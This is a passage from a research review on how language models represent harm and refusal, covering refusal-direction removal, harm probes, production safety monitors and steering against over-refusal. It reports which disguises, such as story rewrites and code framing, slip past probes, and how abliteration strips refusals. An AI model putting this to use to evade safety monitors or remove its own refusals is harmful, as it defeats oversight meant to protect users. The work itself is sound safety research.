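A model that misses the harm in a request might still register it in its own answer. To find out, Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. For every harmful prompt they obtained both a refusal and a harmful answer, using removal of the refusal direction to get the second. If b, h and s are the average activations for harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals, their two new directions are

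harm in the answer: h − b

refusal in the answer: s − h

The second contrast compares two answers to the same prompts, so the wording of the request cancels out. The answers still differ in content as well as style, because a refusal lacks the dangerous material.

Answers to persona prompts and reworded requests now grouped with other harmful answers, even though the reworded requests had shown no harm signal in the prompt. Answers to disguised requests gave a weaker signal that still set them apart from harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognizes harmful content as it produces it. The harmful answers in this contrast come from harmful prompts and the harmless ones from harmless prompts, so the direction could also reflect differences in subject or style. A single template is an unlikely explanation, because the direction responds to several kinds of jailbreak.

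They also report that a refusal signal appears during these answers, too late to change their course. A simpler explanation is that the signal may come from overlap between the directions they built, without any late attempt to refuse. At layer 27, the cosine between h − b and the refusal direction, s − h, was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Whenever that cosine is positive, harmful answers must on average score higher than harmless ones on the refusal direction.

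HARC is a training method based on these findings. If some jailbreaks succeed by lowering one signal and not the other, training the model to raise both should make it harder to jailbreak. The method penalizes low values of either signal for harmful prompts and answers, and high values for harmless ones. It also trains the model on ordinary refusals and is meant to keep its harmless answers unchanged.

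On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, and refusals on a second over-refusal test stayed about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered the attack success rate to 15.7% but raised XSTest refusals to 23.9%. So the directions carried information that helped the model refuse harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Disguising harmful requests as code still worked 29.0% of the time, down from 35.0%, as one would expect if the model barely represents the disguised requests as harmful to begin with.

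### Why a low cosine proves little

Much of the evidence so far includes a cosine near zero. To interpret one, it helps to know what cosine two random directions would have. That depends on how many dimensions the activations really use, which can be far fewer than the thousands of numbers in each activation. Researchers estimate this with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

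where each λ is the variance of the activations along one axis. If the variance is equal along ten axes and zero along the rest, the ratio is 10.

Reblitz-Richardson measured this ratio at the decision token, the last token before the model's reply, and found values between 8 and 15 in all four models. Activations there vary in so few dimensions that unrelated directions often overlap by chance. The cosine between two random directions in k equally used dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√k, or 0.26 when k is 14.7.

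The next table compares the refusal direction with a direction for moral judgment, computed at the same token from cases where the model was about to approve or disapprove of something. The last column gives the cosine that only 5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Effective dimensions | Cosine of refusal and moral judgment | Exceeded by 5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
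| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

All three cosines are within the range expected by chance. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values in OLMo and Llama as active separation, but values in that range aren't evidence of more separation than chance would produce. Moral directions from different datasets should overlap, but in the same paper's control they overlapped less than the random threshold in OLMo at this token. Because the measurement missed this known relationship, a low value doesn't establish that two directions are unrelated.

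Zhao and colleagues' cosine of about 0.1 compares directions from two different tokens, so these exact thresholds don't apply to it. It shows that the two directions differ, but not what either one represents. The choice of token can determine the result. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction measured downstream of the instruction, and 0.977 with one measured at the end of the instruction. Reblitz-Richardson calls the second figure close to tautological, because at that token the two directions come from overlapping sets of requests.

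### What refusal depends on

Geometry can't establish what the refusal signal depends on, so Reblitz-Richardson ran a causal test on OLMo-3 using pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite outcomes, such as help with embezzling an employer's money and help with managing it honestly. Swapping activations between the requests in each pair shifted both the refusal signal and the moral judgment signal. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped only the part of the activation lying along k directions that represent moral content, and measured what fraction of the full shift remained.

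| Moral directions swapped (k) | Shift in moral judgment | Shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral content kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off. Swapping the harm direction alone produced 0.33 of the full shift in refusal, about as much as any set of moral directions. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. About three-quarters of the shift in refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions.

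A model can represent harm and refusal separately and still use the harm signal as one input to refusal. If so, Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction would be downstream of the harm signal, and adding it would produce refusals even when a request is harmless.

The test used 42 pairs, and the difference between judgment and refusal is less certain than it appears in the table. The estimate was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Refusal also leveled off in a second batch of pairs that Reblitz-Richardson analyzed separately. The test measured an internal signal rather than actual refusals, which are rare in OLMo. Even at the most harmful level, the model refused only about 17% of requests.

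Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral directions at layer 12 produced 85% of the full shift in refusal and 79% of the shift in judgment, while swapping the harm direction alone produced 59% of the shift in refusal. Refusal in Llama seems to depend on moral content broadly. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. In OLMo, removing refusal barely changed moral judgment. Chua and colleagues also found harm and refusal closest together at layer 12 of Llama, so the evidence for separation is least convincing there by both methods.

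The result for Qwen2.5-7B, based on 19 pairs, was indeterminate. For GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports only correlations between directions, with no swapping test. A separate experiment inserted a ready-made argument into that model's reasoning before it answered. An argument that a request was harmful made it refuse 7 out of 7 harmless requests, and the opposite argument made it comply with 6 out of 10 harmful ones. The requests did not change, so the model's refusals in this experiment can depend on how its reasoning describes a request.

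OLMo's developers also released versions of the model from different stages of training, so researchers can see when each signal forms. The moral directions were nearly in their final position by the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction was not close to its final position at the end of pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson applied the usual contrast of harmful and harmless requests to the pretrained model and compared the result with the refusal direction in the finished chat model. The cosine was 0.155, against 0.070 for the top 5% of random directions. If the refusal direction mostly reflected how harmful requests differ from harmless ones in content or wording, much more of it should have been present before the model learned to refuse.

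### The same request in several languages

Translation also varies form while keeping substance. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The model refuses harmful requests more reliably in English. The researchers paired 100 harmful requests with matched harmless ones, translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and computed a harm direction for each language.

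In the middle of the network, these directions were nearly the same. At layer 11 (of layers 0 to 18), the average cosine was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. A probe for the language of the text was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1 but only 40% of the time at layer 11, where chance was 17%. The harm direction therefore varies little between languages where the network carries the least information about language. A direction that only tracked particular words or stock phrases would probably differ more between languages, but the direction could still reflect a layout or type of subject that the translated prompts share.

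Refusal showed up in later layers than harm did. Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied. The difference grew toward the last layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction throughout, with cosines no larger than 0.10. It was very large at the last layer partly because activations there are unusually large. The geometry alone is open to the same doubts raised earlier.

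Steering gives firmer evidence. Adding the harm direction once, at layer 10, made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared by the output. Adding it again at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. The late refusal direction separated refusals from answers cleanly, but steering with it worked at most once in five attempts. In this model, unlike in those Arditi and colleagues studied, the direction that better predicted refusal was less effective at causing it.

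Kompella and Mahajan found that the model represents harm along a shared direction across languages, but separates harmful from harmless requests more strongly in English. The vector separating the two had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and a probe for harm was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. They conclude that the model's weaker safety in Indian languages doesn't come from a failure to detect harm, but weaker detection could still contribute, alongside problems at later stages. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they also found that refusal forms in late layers and that the model complied more often in Indian languages. They did not test whether steering has to continue throughout the answer in that model.

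### What an audit of refusal can certify

The difference between harm and refusal matters when someone uses an internal signal to vouch for a model. People often publish altered copies of open models with the refusals removed. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, describes an audit that looks for such copies without relying on their answers. One of its two measures compares a copy with a trusted original. In each model, it measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the original's refusal directions, and then takes the ratio

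ρ = gap in the copy / gap in the original

A value near 1 on the first measure suggests that refusal is intact, and a value near 0 suggests that someone has removed it. The second measure detects a characteristic kind of change in the model's weights. Researchers tested the two together on 57 copies without refusals and 37 harmless modifications. A random copy from the first group had a 95% chance of scoring as more suspicious than a random one from the second.

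To make the directions reflect refusal rather than topic or wording, Hurtado built them from 500 pairs of prompts matched by topic and opening verb. This matching does not separate harm from refusal, because the original model would normally refuse every harmful prompt in the set. The better reason to think the measure tracks refusal is that it uses the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by refusal.

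Citing their work, Hurtado states that the measure shows whether the refusal mechanism is present, not whether the model is harmless. A copy that still refuses in the usual way could pass, yet give harmful answers to requests that get past its refusals. A copy could also fail without producing anything harmful. To check the labels, Hurtado had a second classifier judge whether the answers of 59 copies were harmful, rather than whether they were refusals. The two sets of labels disagreed on four copies, three of which had stopped refusing but gave no answers that the second classifier considered harmful.

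## What probes for harmful requests respond to

Even if a model represents harm separately from refusal, a probe trained to detect harm may instead learn to detect the wording of its training prompts. Developers want to use probes to flag dangerous requests because probes read activations the model already computes and so add almost no computation. But a probe that responds to form will flag harmless requests that look dangerous and miss dangerous requests that look ordinary.

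### How to build a harm probe

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They took the harmful prompts from safety benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from general collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. For each prompt, they recorded the activation at the last token in the model's last layer. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two groups as far as it can from the nearest examples of each.

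Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, instead averaged activations over the last eight tokens and used logistic regression. This classifier learns a weight vector w and an offset b, and gives an activation x the score

w · x + b

A score above zero means the probe rates the prompt as more likely harmful than harmless, so zero is the default threshold. Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by harmfulness at one token and by refusal at another, so the choice of token also matters.

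### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Wang and colleagues first trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, holding back a fifth of the prompts for testing. Accuracy on those prompts was above 98% for every combination. They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on datasets not used in training. The table shows four of the 14 probes.

| Model | Harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
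|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

The second probe flagged none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. The best of the 14 probes flagged only 30.5% of the HarmBench prompts.

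Sentence type may be part of the explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to flag questions would do very well on its own datasets, miss most of HarmBench and flag some of the questions in Dolly.

Two further results suggest that the probes relied on simple features. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, still classified 94% to 98% of the held-back prompts correctly. Probes also did about as well on models without chat training as on their chat versions, with both familiar and new datasets. A probe that depended on learned refusals should have done worse on models not trained to refuse.

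### Word counts as a baseline

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same prompts to see how well a classifier could do without a language model. These classifiers count how often each word or short phrase occurs in each group, then assign a new text to the group in which its words are more likely. Using single words and word pairs, they scored between 84% and 100% on prompts from familiar datasets, usually above 95%.

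A probe's score of 99% on such a test is weak evidence that it detects harm, because wording alone is nearly enough to pass. But the comparison doesn't show that the probe relies on wording. Showing that requires prompts that sound harmful but aren't, or that are harmful but sound harmless.

### Swapping out the harm

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of each harmful prompt while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless.

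Accuracy on these swapped prompts ranged from 8.0% to 37.0% across three models and several pairs of training sets. Because every swapped prompt is harmless, accuracy is the share that the probe classified as harmless, and an accuracy of 24.4% is a false positive rate of 75.6%. The probes misclassified most of the swapped prompts as harmful, so the caption of the results table is wrong to state that they "maintain high accuracy" on the swapped text.

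GPT-4o then reworded the swapped prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. The next table gives false positive rates, calculated from the published accuracies, for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Source of the prompts | Swapped prompts flagged | Paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
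| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

For Gemma on AdvBench, the probe responded to both form and substance, but much more to form. Rephrasing harmless text lowered the share flagged by 58 percentage points, while replacing harmful content within the same sentence lowered it by about 23 points, from roughly 99%.

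However, the swap test may exaggerate the problem, because most of the swapped prompts seem to be edited copies of prompts the probe was trained on. The datasets had at most about 500 prompts each, so the held-back fifth of HarmBench would be too small to produce a figure like 24.5%. A probe that has closely fitted the original prompt may flag a near copy more readily than a new harmless prompt with the same structure.

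The paraphrases also changed more than the sentence structure. GPT-4o had been told to swap in words that sounded similar to the originals, which produced some strange text, and the paraphrases probably made it more natural. The drop in false positives could therefore come partly from better English. The paraphrased prompts were also all harmless, so a probe that treated everything in GPT-4o's style as harmless would have passed. Paraphrasing the harmful prompts as well would have exposed such a probe.

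XSTest, the over-refusal test that Chua and colleagues used, contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, such as "How can I kill a person?", that use the same alarming words. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts, which they attribute to trigger words such as "kill". However, the harmless prompts alone can't separate the effect of those words from the effect of phrasing.

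### What the probes learned and what the model represents

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. Their main evidence is that logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the support vector machine, with accuracies of about 23% to 30% on swapped prompts. But all three classifiers learned from the same data, in which harm and phrasing both separated the two groups, so nothing in the training favored harm over phrasing. The result leaves open whether a probe with better training data could find a harm signal in the same activations.

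The researchers' own results suggest that the models do have this information. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, Gemma-3-4b classified 98.5% of HarmBench correctly, while the two probes trained on its activations and tested on new datasets caught 29.5% and 7.5%. Across three models and four datasets, accuracy on direct questions ranged from 96.5% to 100%. However, this test covered only ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, not the swapped prompts, so the models may also have relied partly on wording.

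A plot of the activations suggested the opposite, because harmful prompts and their swapped versions fell in the same clusters. The researchers made the plot with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Sentence structure may dominate those directions, so the plot could miss a harm signal that lies along a direction with less variation.

### Training with the same alarming words on both sides

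A probe can rely less on trigger words if they appear in both the harmful and the harmless training prompts. Tsatsos therefore trained probes on XSTest, using four base models, which are models that developers have not yet turned into chat assistants. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt it had not seen, along with that type's harmful contrast, so that it could not pass by memorizing a type.

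The measure was AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. The text-only comparison is a classifier that counts short character sequences. It did better than a classifier that counts words. OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, includes 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Probe or classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
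|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, every probe beat the text-only classifier by at least 0.15, so the activations contained information that character counts did not. On OR-Bench, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama it was too small to be sure of. Matching words in the training data therefore helped, but it did not produce a probe that works well on other people's prompts.

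The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but about a third of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous and are labeled harmless. Measuring false positives only on Alpaca would therefore have made false alarms seem rare. Some of the flagged OR-Bench prompts may actually be harmful, because their labels come from automated moderation.

A threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts did not carry over either, catching only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. Tsatsos also applied the probes unchanged to reasoning models that another company had trained from the same base models. The probes ranked OR-Bench prompts about as well as before, with the AUC changing by at most 0.042. But they raised many more false alarms, flagging 38% to 68% of the alarming harmless prompts at the default threshold.

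### Changing only the training data

The most direct way to test whether training data causes the false alarms is to change only the data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did this for indirect prompt injection in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In this related kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

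Without using a language model, a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on standard tests of injection probes. Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same conversation with the injection removed, and harmless text formatted like an injection. The table gives the ranges across six open models, for applications included in the probes' training data.

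| Harmless test cases | Flagged after standard training | Flagged after training with matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations without an injection | 41–80% | 4–27% |
| Harmless text that looks like an injection | 92–98% | 3–16% |

With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probe trained on the new examples caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% for the old probe, so the new examples did not reduce sensitivity to attacks. At least for injections, then, most of the false alarms came from the choice of training examples rather than from a limit of probing.

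The probe still raised few false alarms in new applications, but how many attacks it caught depended on the model and the threshold. The matched examples also improved a text-only filter, so better data can reduce false alarms without using activations. A fair comparison therefore requires training the text-only baseline on the same examples as the probe.

### Asking the model to classify first

Models often classify requests well when asked directly, so a probe might do better on activations recorded after such a question. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this on three open models with 13 datasets, always leaving the test dataset out of training. They added a short instruction after the user's prompt and recorded the activation at the end of the instruction.

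One version told the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign", and another told it to use "A" or "B" without explaining those labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, the meaningful labels raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the unexplained ones raised it by 3.6. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean had almost no effect. The gain was similar on Gemma but small on Qwen, where the probe already did well.

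The instruction seems to align different datasets. On Gemma, a direction learned from the other sources of harmful prompts carried over to a new source with an AUC of 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. A direction that carries over so well is less likely to depend on the wording of one dataset. But meaningless labels worked about as well as meaningful ones, so the instruction doesn't need to mention harm to produce the gain. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects real harmfulness.

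AUC also averages over all thresholds, while a probe used as an alarm needs a single threshold with few false positives. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B probe tested on datasets left out of training caught 63.9% of harmful requests at a 3% false positive rate and 45.8% at a 0.4% rate. Prompt Guard 2, a small separate classifier, caught 36.7% at the 0.4% rate. These false positive rates come from entirely harmless datasets, so they may not hold for harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous.

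### Probes in working systems

Interest in monitors that use activations has grown as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors, because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in the future (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

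Google DeepMind has tested probes for requests to help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes it deployed in Gemini. The difference between form and substance is especially important in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders ask about the same things in similar words. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) included harmless examples that are hard to classify in the training data, such as a request to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. Security experts selected and labeled the single-turn examples.

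Their preferred probe scores overlapping ten-token stretches and uses the highest score. The table compares it with a simpler linear probe that averages over the whole prompt, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

| Test prompts | Error | Preferred probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | False alarm | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
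| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | False alarm | 11.48% | 8.20% | 19.67% |
| Plain attack requests | Miss | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attack requests in known jailbreak formats | Miss | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Attack requests rewritten as stories | Miss | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The preferred probe raised false alarms on harmless security requests almost ten times as often as on ordinary coding requests, partly because of how Kramár and colleagues set the threshold. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of false alarms on hard harmless ones. Both probes were trained on hard harmless examples, so the table doesn't show how much those examples helped.

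In the last three rows, the attack requests vary in form but keep largely the same substance. The preferred probe missed fewer attacks in known jailbreak formats than in plain form. The jailbreak formats themselves may raise the probe's score, even though its training data did not include that set of jailbreaks. To test this, researchers would need to put harmless requests into the same formats and count how many the probe flags.

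Rewriting attacks as stories had the opposite effect, raising the miss rate from 8.58% to 42.46%. Because a rewrite could remove the harm, the researchers used an automatic judge to confirm that the model's answers to the stories were harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of the stories as the preferred probe did, so the harm was often detectable from the text.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic tested as the first stage of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe was trained on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and, unlike the probes described so far, monitors the model's answer as well as the request. The researchers set the thresholds so that the probe and a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, each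 flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe caught almost as many jailbreaks as the classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Again, equal false alarm rates on ordinary conversations did not mean equal rates on harmless requests close to the dangerous subject.

The full system deals with this by having the probe pass suspicious conversations to the classifier instead of blocking them. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran a version of the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without affecting users. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The classifier stage therefore cleared about 99% of the conversations it received. These are flag rates, not false positive rates, because some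 flagged conversations may have been real attempts to get dangerous help.

### A minimal test for a harm probe

Four checks can show whether a harm probe depends on form. All four should use the same threshold, chosen in advance on separate data, because a probe that flags everything or nothing can pass some of them.

1. **Compare the probe with word counts.** Train a text-only classifier on the same prompts and test it on the same test set. It should be able to use words, short character sequences and length, as well as position if the prompts come from longer conversations. If it matches the probe, that test set can't show that the probe detects anything beyond wording.

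2. **Swap the substance and keep the form.** Take harmful prompts that the probe has not trained on and replace only the dangerous content. People should check that the new prompts are natural and harmless. The share flagged should fall to about the level for other harmless prompts.

3. **Rewrite the form and keep the substance.** Paraphrase harmful and harmless prompts alike, put both into the same jailbreak templates, and translate both. The probe's verdicts should stay mostly the same. Translation deserves a separate result, because Wang and colleagues worked mainly with English, and the harm probe that Kompella and Mahajan tested was less accurate in Indian languages.

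4. **Test on unseen datasets.** Leave out whole datasets instead of random prompts, and include harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest and OR-Bench both supply these, but a probe trained on one needs to be tested on the other. Report the false positive rate on these prompts separately from the rate on ordinary requests, because ordinary requests usually far outnumber them and would hide the errors in an average.

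## Steering refusal without refusing harmless requests

Steering changes a model's activations, whereas probes only read them. Developers could use steering to correct a model that refuses too little or too much, without retraining it. But it is hard to change how the model treats harmful requests without also changing how it treats harmless ones that resemble them.

### The two operations

Let x be an activation and r a direction of length 1. Researchers steer with one of two formulas:

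adding the direction: x′ = x + αr

projecting it out: x′ = x − (x · r)r

Adding a multiple of r moves every activation the same distance, α. Projecting r out removes each activation's component along r, so it changes some activations a lot and doesn't change those at right angles to r.

Adding αr raises every request's score along r by exactly α, because (x + αr) · r = x · r + α. If a model refuses when this score passes a threshold, a small α causes new refusals only for requests that were already close to it. These may include harmful requests that the model narrowly answered and harmless ones that look harmful. A large α makes the model refuse everything. Projecting out r sets every score to zero, so harmful and harmless requests no longer differ along r.

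If r represents only refusal phrasing, adding it makes an apology more likely whatever the user asks. Adding a direction that represents harm can also make an apology more likely, because it moves the activation for a harmless request toward those for harmful ones. In the worked example from the first section, the two numbers in an activation measured harm and refusal. Adding 3 units of the harm direction (1, 0) to an ordinary request at (0, 0) moves it to (3, 0), where harmful requests lie. A model that refuses harmful requests will then tend to refuse this one too, as Zhao and colleagues found when they added their harmfulness direction to harmless instructions.

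A purer direction is therefore not enough. For steering to be selective, its effect has to depend on the request.

### Different directions, similar trade-offs

Joad and colleagues tested whether the kind of refusal used to build a direction affects how selectively it steers. They computed 11 directions, each from 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. Some of the requests to decline were harmful, such as those for help with crimes. Others were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a human.

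In Gemma-2-9B, the direction for crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the direction for hate speech, but only 0.40 with the direction for incomplete requests. Directions from fresh samples of the same category were nearly identical, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference. Differences in wording might explain part of it, because the categories came from several datasets.

The researchers then steered the model on their four-cell test set. The next table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests the model refused, in that order.

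| Requests used to build the direction | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a human | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At the highest strength, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 98% of harmful requests and 88% of harmless ones. This included the direction from incomplete requests, which need not involve harm.

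At moderate strength, the directions are easier to tell apart and steering is more selective. But much of the difference between directions is in how much strength they need to reach the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. At α = 60, the direction from requests that treat the model as a human produces refusals of 100% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones, almost the same as the crime direction at α = 30. Increasing the strength soon adds mostly refusals of harmless requests. Between α = 10 and α = 30, the crime direction's refusal rate rose by 3 points on harmful requests and 44 points on harmless ones.

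These curves are uncertain at the lowest steering strengths. Both refusal rates should start at 50%, because the unsteered model had refused half of the requests in each group. But Gemma's refusal rate for harmless requests was far below that at α = 10, and the published rates for unsteered Llama-3-8B are 44% and 26%. Comparisons between strengths are more reliable. On Llama, raising α from 0 to 1 along the crime direction increased refusals of harmful requests by 16 percentage points and of harmless requests by 5, and at α = 2.5 the model refused every request.

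In Gemma, projecting out any one category's direction turned at most 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test set into answers. Projecting out a direction built from a mixture of all the categories did so for 46% on average and 74% at best. Many directions can cause refusal, but removing one of them usually leaves enough of the others for the model to keep refusing.

The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the wording of refusals. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on 25 harmful prompts and sorted its refusals by the reason given. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a human, every refusal cited the model's nature or abilities. With the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. When a user asked how to steal from an old lady, the model steered with the direction from incomplete requests replied that it couldn't understand the question. A steered model's stated reason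 for refusing is therefore weak evidence of what it detected in the request.

### Over-refusals grouped by task

If over-refusals have a different internal cause from correct refusals, it might be possible to remove them alone, whereas a global correction to a shared cause would affect both. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for a separate cause in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ordinary tasks on alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas at home. They counted any refusal as an over-refusal, although a translation of dangerous instructions could itself be harmful.

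At each layer they computed two directions:

r = average of harmful, refused requests − average of harmless, answered requests

v = average of harmless, refused requests − average of harmless, answered requests

Projecting out r cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The model already refused none of the harmless requests in that test, so the researchers ran a second comparison that included over-refusals. This comparison also tested a correction that depends on the task.

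| Correction | Over-refusals | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 65% |
| Project out r for every request | 25% | 20% |
| Steer according to the task | 0% | 30% |

The global correction lowered the rate of mistaken refusals by 30 percentage points and the rate of correct refusals by 45 points. Steering by task removed every mistaken refusal in the sample, but it still removed more than half of the correct ones.

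To see why the global correction was imprecise, Maskey and colleagues examined where requests lay in activation space. Over-refused requests lay among the answered requests for the same task, a short distance from the average of those answered requests, rather than in a group near the harmful ones. The researchers measured grouping with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The score for grouping by task was 0.45 in a middle layer. The score for separating refused from answered requests within a task peaked in a later layer, at only 0.17.

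Suppose an over-refused request differs from answered requests for the same task by a vector d, and the cosine between d and r is c. The global correction projects out r, which leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the length of d. Maskey and colleagues found a cosine of 0.41 between r and the average over-refusal direction in one middle layer, and at that value 91% of the length remains. The correction would erase the whole difference along r for harmful requests but only a small part of the difference for over-refusals. Over-refusals still fell by more than half, so the change in behavior doesn't have to match the change in length.

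The evidence that over-refusal depends on the task is strongest in Llama. There, the single best direction captured 79.7% of the set of harmful-refusal directions but only 46.9% of the over-refusal set. The corresponding figures were 78.9% and 74.6% in Qwen2.5-7B, and 73.5% and 67.3% in Gemma-3-4B. Gemma's average over-refusal direction also had a cosine of 0.90 with r, so a global correction should reach much more of the over-refusal signal in Gemma than in Llama. The original Llama dataset contained only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

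The groups of over-refusals might partly reflect instruction wording as well as task. Every translation request used the same instruction template, and a probe could identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer. Testing several wordings of each instruction would show whether over-refusals still grouped by task.

Task wording clearly affects refusal. In a test that put alarming text into 12 task templates, Llama wrongly refused 36.7% of translation requests but only 1.6% of requests to label each word's part of speech. Joad and colleagues also found that over-refusal varied between datasets. An over-refusal direction from a large pool had a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with one from XSTest, though the XSTest direction used just 23 refused prompts, so noise may account for some of the gap.

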